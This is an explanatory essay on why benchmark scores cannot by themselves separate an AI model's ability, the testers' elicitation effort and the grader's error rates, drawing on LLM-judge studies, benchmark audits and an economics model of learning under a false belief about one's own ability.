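# Learning a Grader's Accuracy from Benchmark Scores: Whether Model Ability, Elicitation Effort and Grader Error Can Be Told Apart

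## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to test an AI model. In the simplest case, the model's score is the share of its answers that a grader marks as correct. That share depends on what the model can do, how hard its testers worked to elicit that ability, and how often the grader is wrong. Someone who wants to know one of these usually has only the score, which combines all three.

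Economists have studied the same problem in people. Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, introduce it with a student who hands in an assignment and gets back a mark and nothing else, with no comments and no ticks beside the questions. Say the mark is 9 out of 20. Perhaps she is weak at the subject. Perhaps she is good at it and barely studied. Or perhaps she got 18 answers right and the professor marked half of them wrong. The mark fits every one of these stories, and what she should do next depends on which is true: studying pays less under a professor who throws away half of her correct answers. (Marray and colleagues went on to put paid subjects in her position, with a computerised marker as the professor.)

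A developer who reads "60%" off a leaderboard seems at first to be in the same position as the student. *Ability* (a) is what the model brings to the task, apart from effort and grading. *Elicitation effort* (e) is what the testers do to bring that ability out, through prompts, tools, the number of attempts, extra training on the kind of task at hand, the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write, and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and runs its steps. Unlike the student, who does her own studying, a model depends on its testers for this effort. Ability and effort together determine the *true success rate* (θ), the share of answers that are actually correct at that level of effort. The *grader* is whatever marks an answer right or wrong, and the *score* (p) is the share it marks right.

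Elicitation effort can change a score a great deal or hardly at all. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute gave six models far larger token budgets than testers normally allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and by about as much on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. Both averages had a wide spread, and the FrontierMath result came from only 12 problems. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. A low score at a small budget may therefore come from a weak model or from the budget itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

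A scaffold can do so much of the task that the score no longer depends on the model's ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

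### Graders and their typical errors

For programming tasks, the grader is normally a set of *unit tests*, short programs that run the submitted code and check the result. Their typical fault is requiring details that the task doesn't specify. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source projects, asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This rate can't be assumed to hold for all 500 problems, because the review covered only those the model struggled with. Tests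 can also be too thin, so that an incomplete fix passes. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

An *answer key* holds a reference answer for each question, and often a program compares the model's answer with it. Programs are bad at recognising a right answer written in a different form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth on top. The key gives the tension as (√6/18)·P. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same number, but the program gave it zero. Keys can also be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists mistakes from older benchmarks that reappear unchanged in newer ones, sometimes across many generated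 variants of a question.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a grader. It is popular because it can grade answers with different wordings, and its best-known fault is giving too much credit. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics answers without a reference solution, and on 13 questions all five gave full marks where the human marker had given none. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each required point was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

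An LLM judge can, however, grade almost perfectly when it has a reference answer and the answer format is simple. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics questions, the judge agreed with rule-based grading on 99.31% of about 70,000 runs with whole-number answers.

Testers mostly check these graders against people, and people disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three certified Thai bar examiners mark the same essays under the same official regulation. One examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 to essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The regulation does not settle who was right. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, expert graders agreed with one another 70.8%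 of the time, so the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with the experts looks better than it would on its own.

This disagreement is a problem for the definition of θ, which assumes that an answer is either correct or not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human graders agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving their disputes. The mathematics below needs the same assumption, which is reasonable for whole-number answers but harder to justify for legal essays.

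### From true success rate to score

A grader can fail in two directions, and it takes two numbers to describe it. *Sensitivity* (q1) is the share of correct answers that the grader marks as correct. *Specificity* (q0) is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) contains the counts for a real grader, an LLM judge marking GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, with human verdicts on the same answers. Taking the human verdict as the truth, 100 answers divide up like this:

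| | In fact correct | In fact wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge marks wrong | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and specificity is 27.1/28.0, or 0.97. The score is 62.1% while the true success rate is 72.0%, because this judge, unlike Zhu's, is strict and tends to reject answers that are right but underspecified. The judge and humans agree on 88.3% of the answers, but the agreement rate doesn't show that nearly all the errors are right answers marked wrong.

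The table also contains the general formula. Of all answers, a share θ is correct, and the grader accepts a fraction q1 of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is wrong, and the grader lets through a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding up what it accepts gives the expected score:

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

For the legal judge that is 0.85 × 0.72 + 0.03 × 0.28, or about 0.62, as expected. Since θ depends on ability and effort, it can be written as θ(a, e), and the score is then a single number that depends on four unknowns.

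Lee and colleagues rearrange the equation into p = (1 − q0) + (q1 + q0 − 1)·θ to show how the grader affects a score. The coefficient of θ, J = q1 + q0 − 1, is the *grader informativeness*. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 has J = 0.6, so a true improvement of ten percentage points raises the score by only six, and a model that gets everything wrong still scores 30%. This grader overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above it. At J = 0, the verdict does not depend on whether the answer is correct. This can happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave the grader of their data-collection benchmark invented records with tidy paperwork, and it scored them 0.987, the same as the true records.

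The equation simplifies by treating q1 and q0 as properties of the grader that are the same for every model. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Such a strict test accepts correct code from a model that remembers the parameter but rejects correct code from one that doesn't, so its sensitivity depends on the model.

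### Three situations behind one score

Even with the simplification, a score of 60% is compatible with quite different facts. Here are 100 answers under a perfect grader, a strict one that rejects a fifth of all correct answers, and a lenient one that accepts three wrong answers in ten:

| Grader | Answers in fact correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
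| Perfect (q1 = 1, q0 = 1) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Strict (q1 = 0.8, q0 = 1) | 75 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Lenient (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7) | 50 | 45 | 15 | 60% |

Running more questions reduces one kind of uncertainty in a score, the sampling noise that comes from which questions happen to be drawn. With 100 questions, a score of 60% has a 95% margin of about ten points either way. With 10,000 independent questions, the margin shrinks to about one point.

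Even if the developer had infinitely many questions and knew that p is exactly 0.60, all three rows of the table would fit. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. Scores identify p, but they do not identify θ unless something else fixes q1 and q0, and for the same reason they do not identify q1 or q0 either. The margins of error that testers ordinarily print beside a score cover only the noise; as Lee and colleagues point out, the standard methods for calculating them assume that the grader makes no errors. With a bad grader, a narrow margin therefore shows that p has been measured precisely, not θ.

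Zhang and colleagues encountered the distinction in one of their own tests. Their scaffold left the model a single decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault, and in 120 episodes no model skipped. Nobody can learn from such data what skipping would have done, and in their words "no sample size repairs it". A different kind of data would help. For example, a developer who knew q1 and q0 from another source could solve the score equation for θ.

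The developer needs to respond differently in each case. Suppose the target is 80%. If the grader is perfect, the 40 failures are real and the developer has to raise θ, either by training the model if it lacks ability or by putting more effort into elicitation if the test used too little. The score doesn't show which is needed, since a weak model tested well and a strong model tested carelessly can both have θ = 0.60. If the grader is strict, 15 of the 40 failures are correct answers, and the developer needs to fix the grader. Training the model on this grader's verdicts might teach it little more than the notation used in the answer key. If the grader is lenient, the developer also needs to fix it first, but this will lower the score to 50% and leave more work to do on the model than expected.

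Strict graders are also easier to detect than lenient ones, because people investigate failures. Ansari and colleagues audited three physics benchmarks by examining questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 148 of the 152 cases to the grader or to faulty questions and reference answers, and only four to the model. The audit is informative about the grader's sensitivity but gives almost no information about its specificity, because it excluded any question on which the grader had accepted a wrong answer.

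When developers find the fault, they tend to fix several things at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then discovered that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. The model was the same throughout, so none of the 53-point gain came from training, but the two scores are not enough to determine how much came from better grading and how much from better elicitation.

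## What scores from a single grader leave undetermined

The score equation, p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ), has three unknowns: the true success rate θ, the grader's sensitivity q1 and its specificity q0. Testing more models on the same benchmark doesn't help, because each model adds one equation but also its own unknown θ. Ten models, for example, give ten equations with twelve unknowns.

More data helps when it adds equations faster than unknowns. *Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems*, a 2026 position paper on comparing machine-learning methods, gives an example in which the gap between two methods' scores had three causes: the algorithm, its fit to the shape of the workload, and its fit to the hardware. Each further workload mixed the same causes in different proportions, adding an equation but no new unknowns. The uncertainty about the algorithm's contribution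 was 0.75 with one workload, about the same as before any data, and 0.012 with five. It dropped sharply at the third workload, when there were as many equations as causes.

### Bounds from one score

Even with too few equations, a score can rule out some values. Suppose the grader never passes a wrong answer. Then q0 = 1 and the equation reduces to p = q1·θ. Neither factor can be larger than 1, so neither can be smaller than p. If the score is 60%, the model got at least 60% of the answers right and the grader accepts at least 60% of correct answers. If q1 is exactly 0.6, every answer was correct.

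Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used this reasoning to estimate how many people had COVID-19 early in the pandemic. He assumed that the tests gave no false positives and, based on the medical literature, that they detected between 70% and 95% of infections. If a grader never accepted wrong answers and accepted between 70% and 95% of correct ones, a score of 60% would imply that θ is between 63% and 86%.

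Stoye also warns against guessing what share of negative results are mistaken. Two other economists had assumed that a negative test had a 60% to 90% chance of being correct. This implies that at least a tenth of the people tested are infected even if every test comes back negative. If a tenth of the tests come back positive, the same assumption implies that the tests detect only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low to be plausible. A developer who guesses that at least a tenth of the answers marked wrong are actually correct makes the same mistake, because a model that scored zero would then have a true success rate of at least 10%.

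Most graders pass some wrong answers. If both error rates are unknown, a single score is compatible with any θ from 0 to 1. For example, a grader that ignores the answers and passes 60% of them at random has q1 = 0.6 and q0 = 0.4, so J = 0. It gives 60% both to a model that gets everything right and to one that gets everything wrong.

Excluding such useless graders doesn't narrow the range. A model with no correct answers scores 60% if the grader accepts all correct answers and 60% of wrong ones (J = 0.4). A perfect model also scores 60% if the grader rejects all wrong answers and 40% of correct ones (J = 0.6).

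The score does put a weak limit on the grader, provided that the grader accepts correct answers at least as often as wrong ones. The score is then a weighted average of the two acceptance rates, q1 and 1 − q0, and has to lie between them. At 60%, sensitivity is at least 60% and specificity at least 40%. Tighter limits have to come from somewhere else. Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

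so a developer who knew that q1 is at least 0.8 and q0 at least 0.9 could place θ between 56% and 75%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) takes this approach to LLM graders, with limits that come from separate validation of the grader.

### Comparing two models under the same grader

Often a developer only wants to know which of two models is better, and this is much easier. If the grader has the same error rates on both models' answers, subtracting one score equation from the other removes the constant term:

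p(A) − p(B) = J · (θ(A) − θ(B))

As long as J is above 0, the better model gets the higher expected score, but the gap shrinks. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, models with true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 score 0.60 and 0.72, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 12. Detecting the smaller gap above the sampling noise takes about 2.7 times as many questions.

Because J is never above 1, the true lead is at least as large as the lead in scores. J also cancels when one gap is divided by another, so a third model that scores 0.66 is truly halfway between the first two, whatever the grader's error rates.

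The scores of a whole leaderboard also narrow the grader's possible error rates more than one score does. If the weakest model scores 10% and the strongest 85%, specificity must be at least 90% and sensitivity at least 85%. A model that scores 60% then has a θ between 56% and 71%. This range can be calculated without checking any answers, but it is valid only if the grader has the same two error rates on the weakest and the strongest model. That is doubtful, since a strong model's wrong answers are probably more plausible and harder for a grader to catch.

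Errors in an answer key come closest to meeting the assumption, because every model is graded against the same key. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about how much time and memory code needs, an estimated 16% of the labels are wrong. In simulations, the shared errors mostly lowered all scores together, which left differences of around one percentage point between models. Treating the errors as independent for each model overstated the random variation in the gap between models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. In one of the benchmark's tasks, though, each model's own program has its own label, so the models don't share the errors in the same way.

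Errors in an answer key can change how models rank even when all of them are graded against the same key. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) corrected the labels of well-known image collections, then gradually removed correctly labelled images so that mislabelled ones made up a growing share of the test. At certain points, the ranking of two models changed. If the error rates had been equal for both models and J had been positive, the original and corrected labels would have ranked them the same way, so the errors must have affected the models unequally. Measuring how unequal a grader's errors are requires trusted labels.

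### Why partial credit is harder

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, asked when an LLM judge can rank models without trusted labels. If the judge only marks answers right or wrong, its scores identify the ranking under mild assumptions, even if the judge is weak. With three or more grades, identifying the ranking requires further knowledge about the judge.

They assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and that better answers tend to get better grades, which for right/wrong grading means J > 0. Under right/wrong grading, a model with only wrong answers would score 1 − q0, and a model with only correct answers would score q1. A real model scores a fraction θ of the way from the first to the second. Both of these limits depend on the judge and are unknown, but whatever they are, the model with the higher θ gets the higher score.

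When the grades are no credit, half credit and full credit, a model's result consists of three shares that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The grader determines three points, one for each true grade, which form a smaller triangle around the models. A model's true share of each grade is the area of the triangle it forms with the other two corners, divided by the area of the smaller triangle. Several triangles of different shapes can enclose the same models, and changing the shape can reverse the models' order.

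In a made-up example, two models each give 100 answers, with one point for half credit and two for full credit. The judge may be perfect, or it may give nothing to a quarter of the answers that deserve half credit and grade the rest correctly.

| | No credit | Half credit | Full credit | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, as graded | 40 | 15 | 45 | 1.05 |
| Model B, as graded | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 |
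| Model A, in truth, if the judge is harsh | 35 | 20 | 45 | 1.10 |
| Model B, in truth, if the judge is harsh | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.20 |

A is better if the judge is perfect, but B is better if the judge is harsh, because B has many more half-right answers for the judge to mark down. The assumptions don't exclude the harsh judge, since it applies the same rule to both models and grades most answers at every level correctly. More questions therefore wouldn't show which model is better.

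Converting the grades to pass or fail afterwards doesn't restore the simple result. If half credit counts as a pass, the harsh judge fails 5 of the 65 answers from A that should pass and 20 of the 100 from B, so its sensitivity is no longer the same for both models.

In practice, the problem is serious for some datasets and harmless for others. *LLMs Judging LLMs*, the 2026 version of the work, varied its assumptions about the judges' quality and found that rankings based on judges alone held up in many of the datasets but not all. Margins of error that accounted for uncertainty about the judge contained the true value far more often than the usual margins did.

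### Regrading the same answer

An easy way to check a grader is to have it grade the same answers again. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists this among the common remedies in evaluations that don't explicitly estimate the judge's error rates. LLM judges generate text partly at random, so their verdicts can change between runs. This matters most where a result depends on many small verdicts. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, each decision to pass a submission requires every relevant rubric item to pass, so a single changed rating can change the outcome. To choose a judge, the researchers therefore had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 52 submissions four times each.

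If two verdicts on the same answer differ, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement gives a minimum for the error rate. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the judge Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. If every case had one right judgment, at least one of the three was wrong in each of the other 38.7% of cases, so at least 12.9% of all its judgments were wrong.

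Agreement between repeated runs does not show that a grader is accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time. A unit test that requires a function called `get_annotation` will reject, on every run, a correct solution that uses another name. LLM judges can also be consistently wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings on 97.3% of repeats and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, yet LLaMA agreed less with human raters. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

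A tester can expose some repeated mistakes by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers judges that pick the better of two answers. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pair repeatedly in the same order on MT-Bench, its runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time. When the testers swapped the order of the answers, 18.9% of its verdicts changed on MT-Bench and 36.7% on the harder JudgeBench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the swap changed 3.5% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 2.0% on JudgeBench. Swapping the order would not expose a judge that always prefers the longer answer.

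Averaging over many runs removes the random part of the error and leaves the repeated part. A majority vote can even make the repeated part worse. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time, a majority vote over many runs will accept it almost always. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random the judge's output is. Lowering it to zero changed the judges' average severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000. A developer can thus make a judge look more reliable by lowering the temperature, while its grades remain about as harsh or lenient as before.

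### Plateaus below 100%

Scores on a benchmark sometimes rise and then level off, say at 90%. This could mean that the best models now answer everything correctly and the missing tenth is the grader's error, since θ = 1 gives p = q1. But the plateau alone doesn't establish that explanation.

But θ = 1 is an assumption. The scores would also level off at 90% if the grader were perfect and all the models failed the same hardest tenth of the tasks. Or the grader might accept every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, while the models stayed at θ = 0.8. Every answer it rejected would then be wrong, and it would accept just as many wrong answers. Testers can also cause a plateau by setting a token budget too small for the longest tasks or using a scaffold that lacks a necessary tool. If J is above 0, the plateau does show that sensitivity is at least 90%, so the grader rejects at most 10%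 of correct answers and may reject none.

Someone has to read the failed answers to find out which explanation is right, as Ansari and colleagues did for their physics benchmarks. Their scores alone fit a weaker model with a better grader as well as they fit a stronger model with a worse one.

Memorised answers can also raise a score above the limit that a bad grader would otherwise impose. If the answer key is wrong, a model that saw it during training can repeat the mistake and get a point that a correct solution would lose. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the full set of 500 problems, or 16.4%. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most about 84%, and anything higher would be evidence of memorisation. The audit includes a real example of memorisation, in which GPT-5.2 remembered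 an unstated parameter.

A high score without a plateau therefore does not prove that the grader is good. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats high scores as a sign of broader ability only if the benchmark data was not used in training, and notes that it is often unclear how much the benchmark and training data overlap.

### The case for a stated theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that every step from a score to a claim about capability relies on a theory of how capability produces answers, and that evaluators should state theirs. The usual unstated theory comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for people: an observed result is the true score plus a random error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson think this fails for language models, whose results also depend systematically on how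 a question is worded. They add a term for the wording:

result = true accuracy + effect of the wording + random error

Adding any constant c to the true accuracy and subtracting it from the effect of every wording leaves their sum unchanged, so the data are the same. A model with 70% true accuracy and wordings that have no effect gives the same results as a model with 60% true accuracy and wordings that each raise its score by ten points. One such pair is enough to prove that accuracy is not identified.

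They extend the proof to item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer is an S-shaped function of ability minus the question's difficulty. The extended proof has a slip as written, because the curve isn't straight and so adding c to ability doesn't add c to the chance of success. The conclusion still holds if the wording effect can make up the difference on each question, which the model doesn't rule out.

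Jo and Wilson resolve this by assuming that the effect of wording averages zero over all natural ways of asking a question, which leaves only one possible value of c. They then average the results over many random rewordings. They tried this with seven small open models on eight tasks, using 20 rewordings per question. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different result, by up to 15 points in either direction. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the difference was at most 8 points. Some of this may come from poor rewordings, so they treat their results as an upper limit on the models' sensitivity to wording.

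A benchmark's task structure and score format can have a similar effect. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks using 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or score format correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Two benchmarks can therefore give similar results because they share a format, and a benchmark that ranks models correctly on its own tasks may still be measuring something other than the ability in its title.

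Averaging over 20 rewordings doesn't remove grader error, because a wrong answer key stays wrong in all of them. There is also no reason to assume that a grader's errors average zero, since Zhu's science judge was lenient and the legal judge strict. Determining c therefore requires information other than the scores. If a developer uses a firm belief about the model's ability, any shortfall that this belief doesn't explain will look like grader error.

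## How a false belief about ability distorts what is learned about the grader

A firm belief about ability is enough to split a score into its causes, but the split will be wrong if the belief is false. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) show in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* that a person who acts on such mistaken conclusions ends up, in many situations, worse off than if she had never adjusted her behaviour.

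Their learner does the same task again and again. Each time she chooses an action e and then sees her output:

output = Q(e, a, φ) + noise

Here a is her ability and φ (phi) is the *fundamental*, an outside factor she can't observe. Both are constant, and the noise averages zero. Output rises with ability and φ, and a higher φ makes a higher action worthwhile. In the student's case, e is how much she studies and φ is the share of her correct answers that the professor marks as correct. That share is the sensitivity q1 in the score equation. The example assumes the professor never marks a wrong answer as correct.

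The learner is certain of a false value for her own ability, but otherwise reasons correctly. She starts with an open mind about φ, updates by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence), and always takes the action that looks best given her current beliefs. Bayes' rule can't change a belief held with certainty, so she responds to every surprise by revising her beliefs about φ instead.

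### A student who overrates herself

One of the cases in the paper is about effort. With a simple choice for the cost of studying, it looks like this:

Q = (a + e)φ − e²/2

The student gets a answers right without studying and e more by studying. The professor accepts a share φ of her right answers, and the burden of studying is equivalent to losing e²/2 marks. A little more study earns φ marks per extra right answer and adds e to the burden, so her best effort is e = φ, which doesn't depend on her ability a.

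Suppose that her true ability is 1 and the true φ is 0.5, counting answers in tens. She gets ten answers right without studying, and the professor accepts half of all correct answers. The right effort is 0.5, or five more correct answers. But she believes that her ability is 2, so she thinks she gets twenty right before she opens a book. Say she starts with the correct belief about the professor, and keeps each level of effort long enough for the noise to average out before she reconsiders:

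| Believed φ | Answers gained by studying | Marks expected | Marks received | φ that would explain the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 0.283 |
| 0.283 | 2.8 | 6.45 | 6.41 | 0.281 |
| 0.281 | 2.8 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 0.281 |

In the first row she thinks she handed in 25 correct answers and she received 7.5 marks, so she infers that the professor accepts 30% of correct answers. Studying now seems less worthwhile, so she studies less. Her marks then fall further than she expected, and the professor seems even harsher. Her estimate settles at φ ≈ 0.28. If her effort had been fixed at 0.5, her estimate would have settled at 0.30. That estimate is also wrong, but it would have done no harm because she would still have been studying the right amount.

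To find the resting point directly, Heidhues and colleagues define a *surprise function*. Write A and Φ for the true ability and fundamental, ã for the believed ability, and e*(φ) for the action that looks best to someone who believes φ. The average surprise is what she gets minus what she expects:

surprise(φ) = Q(e*(φ), A, Φ) − Q(e*(φ), ã, φ)

For the student, the cost of studying cancels and the surprise becomes 0.5(1 + φ) − φ(2 + φ). At φ = 0.5 it is −0.5, which corresponds to the five missing marks in the first row of the table. A *stable belief* is a value of φ at which the surprise is zero. Setting the expression to zero gives φ² + 1.5φ − 0.5 = 0, whose only positive solution is about 0.281.

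A stable belief is a special case of the equilibrium that Esponda and Pouzo (2014) define in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. They consider people who may not include the truth among the possibilities they consider. Such people are in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when they do what is best given their belief, and that belief fits the results better than any other they are willing to consider. Which belief fits best depends on what people do, because their actions affect the results. The student's belief fits perfectly, at least for the results she sees at her settled level of effort.

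When a learner's picture of the world is wrong, her beliefs may never settle, as in an example Nyarko published in 1991. Heidhues and colleagues prove that their learner's beliefs reach the stable belief with probability 1, provided there is a limit to how strongly output responds to a change in ability, φ or the action. The effort case meets this condition if effort, ability and φ have upper limits and ability can't come too close to zero. Heidhues and colleagues mostly assume that the learner considers only the current round. If she also plans ahead, and so might try an action just to learn from it, they can prove the result when output is linear in φ, as it is for the student.

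The more a student overestimates her ability, the less effort she makes in the long run. A student who believes her ability is 1.5 settles at an effort of 0.37, while one who believes it is 3 settles at 0.19. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) proves that this pattern also holds for learners who plan ahead.

### Why underconfidence corrects itself

Now suppose the student underrates her ability, believing it is 0.5. At first she expects 5 marks and gets 7.5. She thinks she handed in ten correct answers, so she concludes that the professor accepts 75% of them, and studies more. She then expects 9.4 marks but gets 8.75, so she lowers her estimate to 70%. After smaller corrections, it settles at about 71%. If she had kept her effort at 0.5, her estimate would have stayed at 75%.

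Being free to adjust how much they study moves the overconfident student's estimate of the professor further from the true value of 0.5, from 0.30 to 0.28, and moves the underconfident student's closer to it, from 0.75 to 0.71. In both cases the adjustment turns out worse than the student expected. The overconfident student thinks she gives up only 0.3 marks for each answer she no longer studies for, but she gives up 0.5. The underconfident student expects each further answer to earn her 0.75 marks, but it earns her 0.5. Both therefore lower their estimates, although the first student's was already too low and only the second's was too high.

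Heidhues and colleagues also conclude that underconfidence does little harm while overconfidence can be ruinous. They prove this for a different kind of task, in which the learner has to match her action to φ and loses output when she misses:

Q = a + φ − L(e − φ)

A politician who has to match drug policy to the state of the country's drug problem is one of their examples. Let the loss L be 0.9 for each unit by which the action misses (with the corner at zero smoothed off), and let the learner misjudge her ability by 1:

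| | Error in φ if the action stays at the right value | Error in φ if she adjusts | Output lost by adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates her ability by 1 | −0.53 | −10 | 9 |
| Underrates her ability by 1 | +10 | +0.53 | 0.47 |

The overconfident learner loses nine times the amount by which she overrated herself, whereas the underconfident learner can lose at most the amount by which she underrated herself. A larger loss would give the underconfident learner bad results that neither her low opinion of herself nor her high opinion of φ could explain.

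The overconfident learner's belief is less accurate when misses do more harm. Her error is 10 when each unit of a miss lowers her result by 0.9, but it would be 2 if each unit lowered her result by 0.5. More harmful misses produce worse results, and she can attribute those results only to φ.

The direction of the feedback carries over from the matching task to marking, but the claim that overconfidence is far more harmful does not. Measured by marks minus the burden of studying, the overconfident student loses 3.8% of what she could have had. The underconfident student loses 3.4%, although her error about herself is only half as large. If the overconfident student had also been wrong by 0.5, she would have lost 1.4%. The share of answers a professor accepts can't fall below zero, which limits how harsh the overconfident student can believe the professor to be.

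### When the false belief is harmless

The spiral also depends on how the best action varies with ability and φ. Heidhues and colleagues show that it is sufficient if, when a higher φ calls for a higher action, higher ability calls for a lower action or makes no difference. Delegation is an example of the first case, because a manager should delegate more to an able colleague and less if she is very able herself. In the student's case, ability makes no difference to the best level of effort.

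If higher ability calls for a higher action, an overconfident learner starts with an action that is too high. Her first disappointment makes her lower it, which is an improvement. But if the best action responds much more strongly to φ than to ability, relative to how strongly each affects output, she lowers it too far and the spiral begins.

In one type of task she stops at exactly the right point. Suppose studying is useless without talent, and talent is useless without studying:

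Q = a·e·φ − e²/2

The best effort is now a·φ. With a true ability of 1 and a true φ of 0.5, it is 0.5 as before. A student who believes that her ability is 2 starts with an effort of 1. She expects 1 unit of marks, gets 0.5, and concludes that φ is 0.25. Her best effort now seems to be 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is correct. She overestimates both her ability and the professor's harshness by a factor of two, and because these errors cancel, she gets exactly the marks she expects from then on.

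Heidhues and colleagues' Proposition 5 generalises this. If output depends on ability and φ only through some combination of the two, a learner with a false belief about her ability will always end up taking the best action, whatever the true and believed values. The combination is the product a·φ in the last example, and in a team it might be the members' total talent. The learner gets the combination right even though she gets both parts wrong, and she needs only the combination to choose her action. A slightly weaker converse also holds. If she always ends up taking the best action, some function of this kind must describe her long-run behaviour, although the real output function may look different.

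Non-identifiability protects the learner here, though it is usually a problem, because nothing she does under this professor requires her to know ability and φ separately. In the effort case, (a + e)φ, ability only adds to her marks, while φ also determines how much studying raises them. If she blames the wrong one for her marks, she will choose the wrong level of effort.

The protection covers only the choice of e. The student in the product case still believes that the professor throws away three quarters of her correct answers. If she were deciding whether to appeal her marks or move to another class, she would use an estimate of φ that is half the true value. Someone trying to measure the grader would also get the wrong answer.

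### No reason for self-doubt

Proposition 6 shows that even a fairly demanding check would not reveal the overconfident student's mistake. For each assignment, she subtracts the mark her settled belief predicts from the mark she received. If her belief were correct, the differences would be noise with a distribution she knows. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the differences have exactly that distribution, including the expected average and spread. The same is true of any subset of assignments she picks in advance, such as every tenth one.

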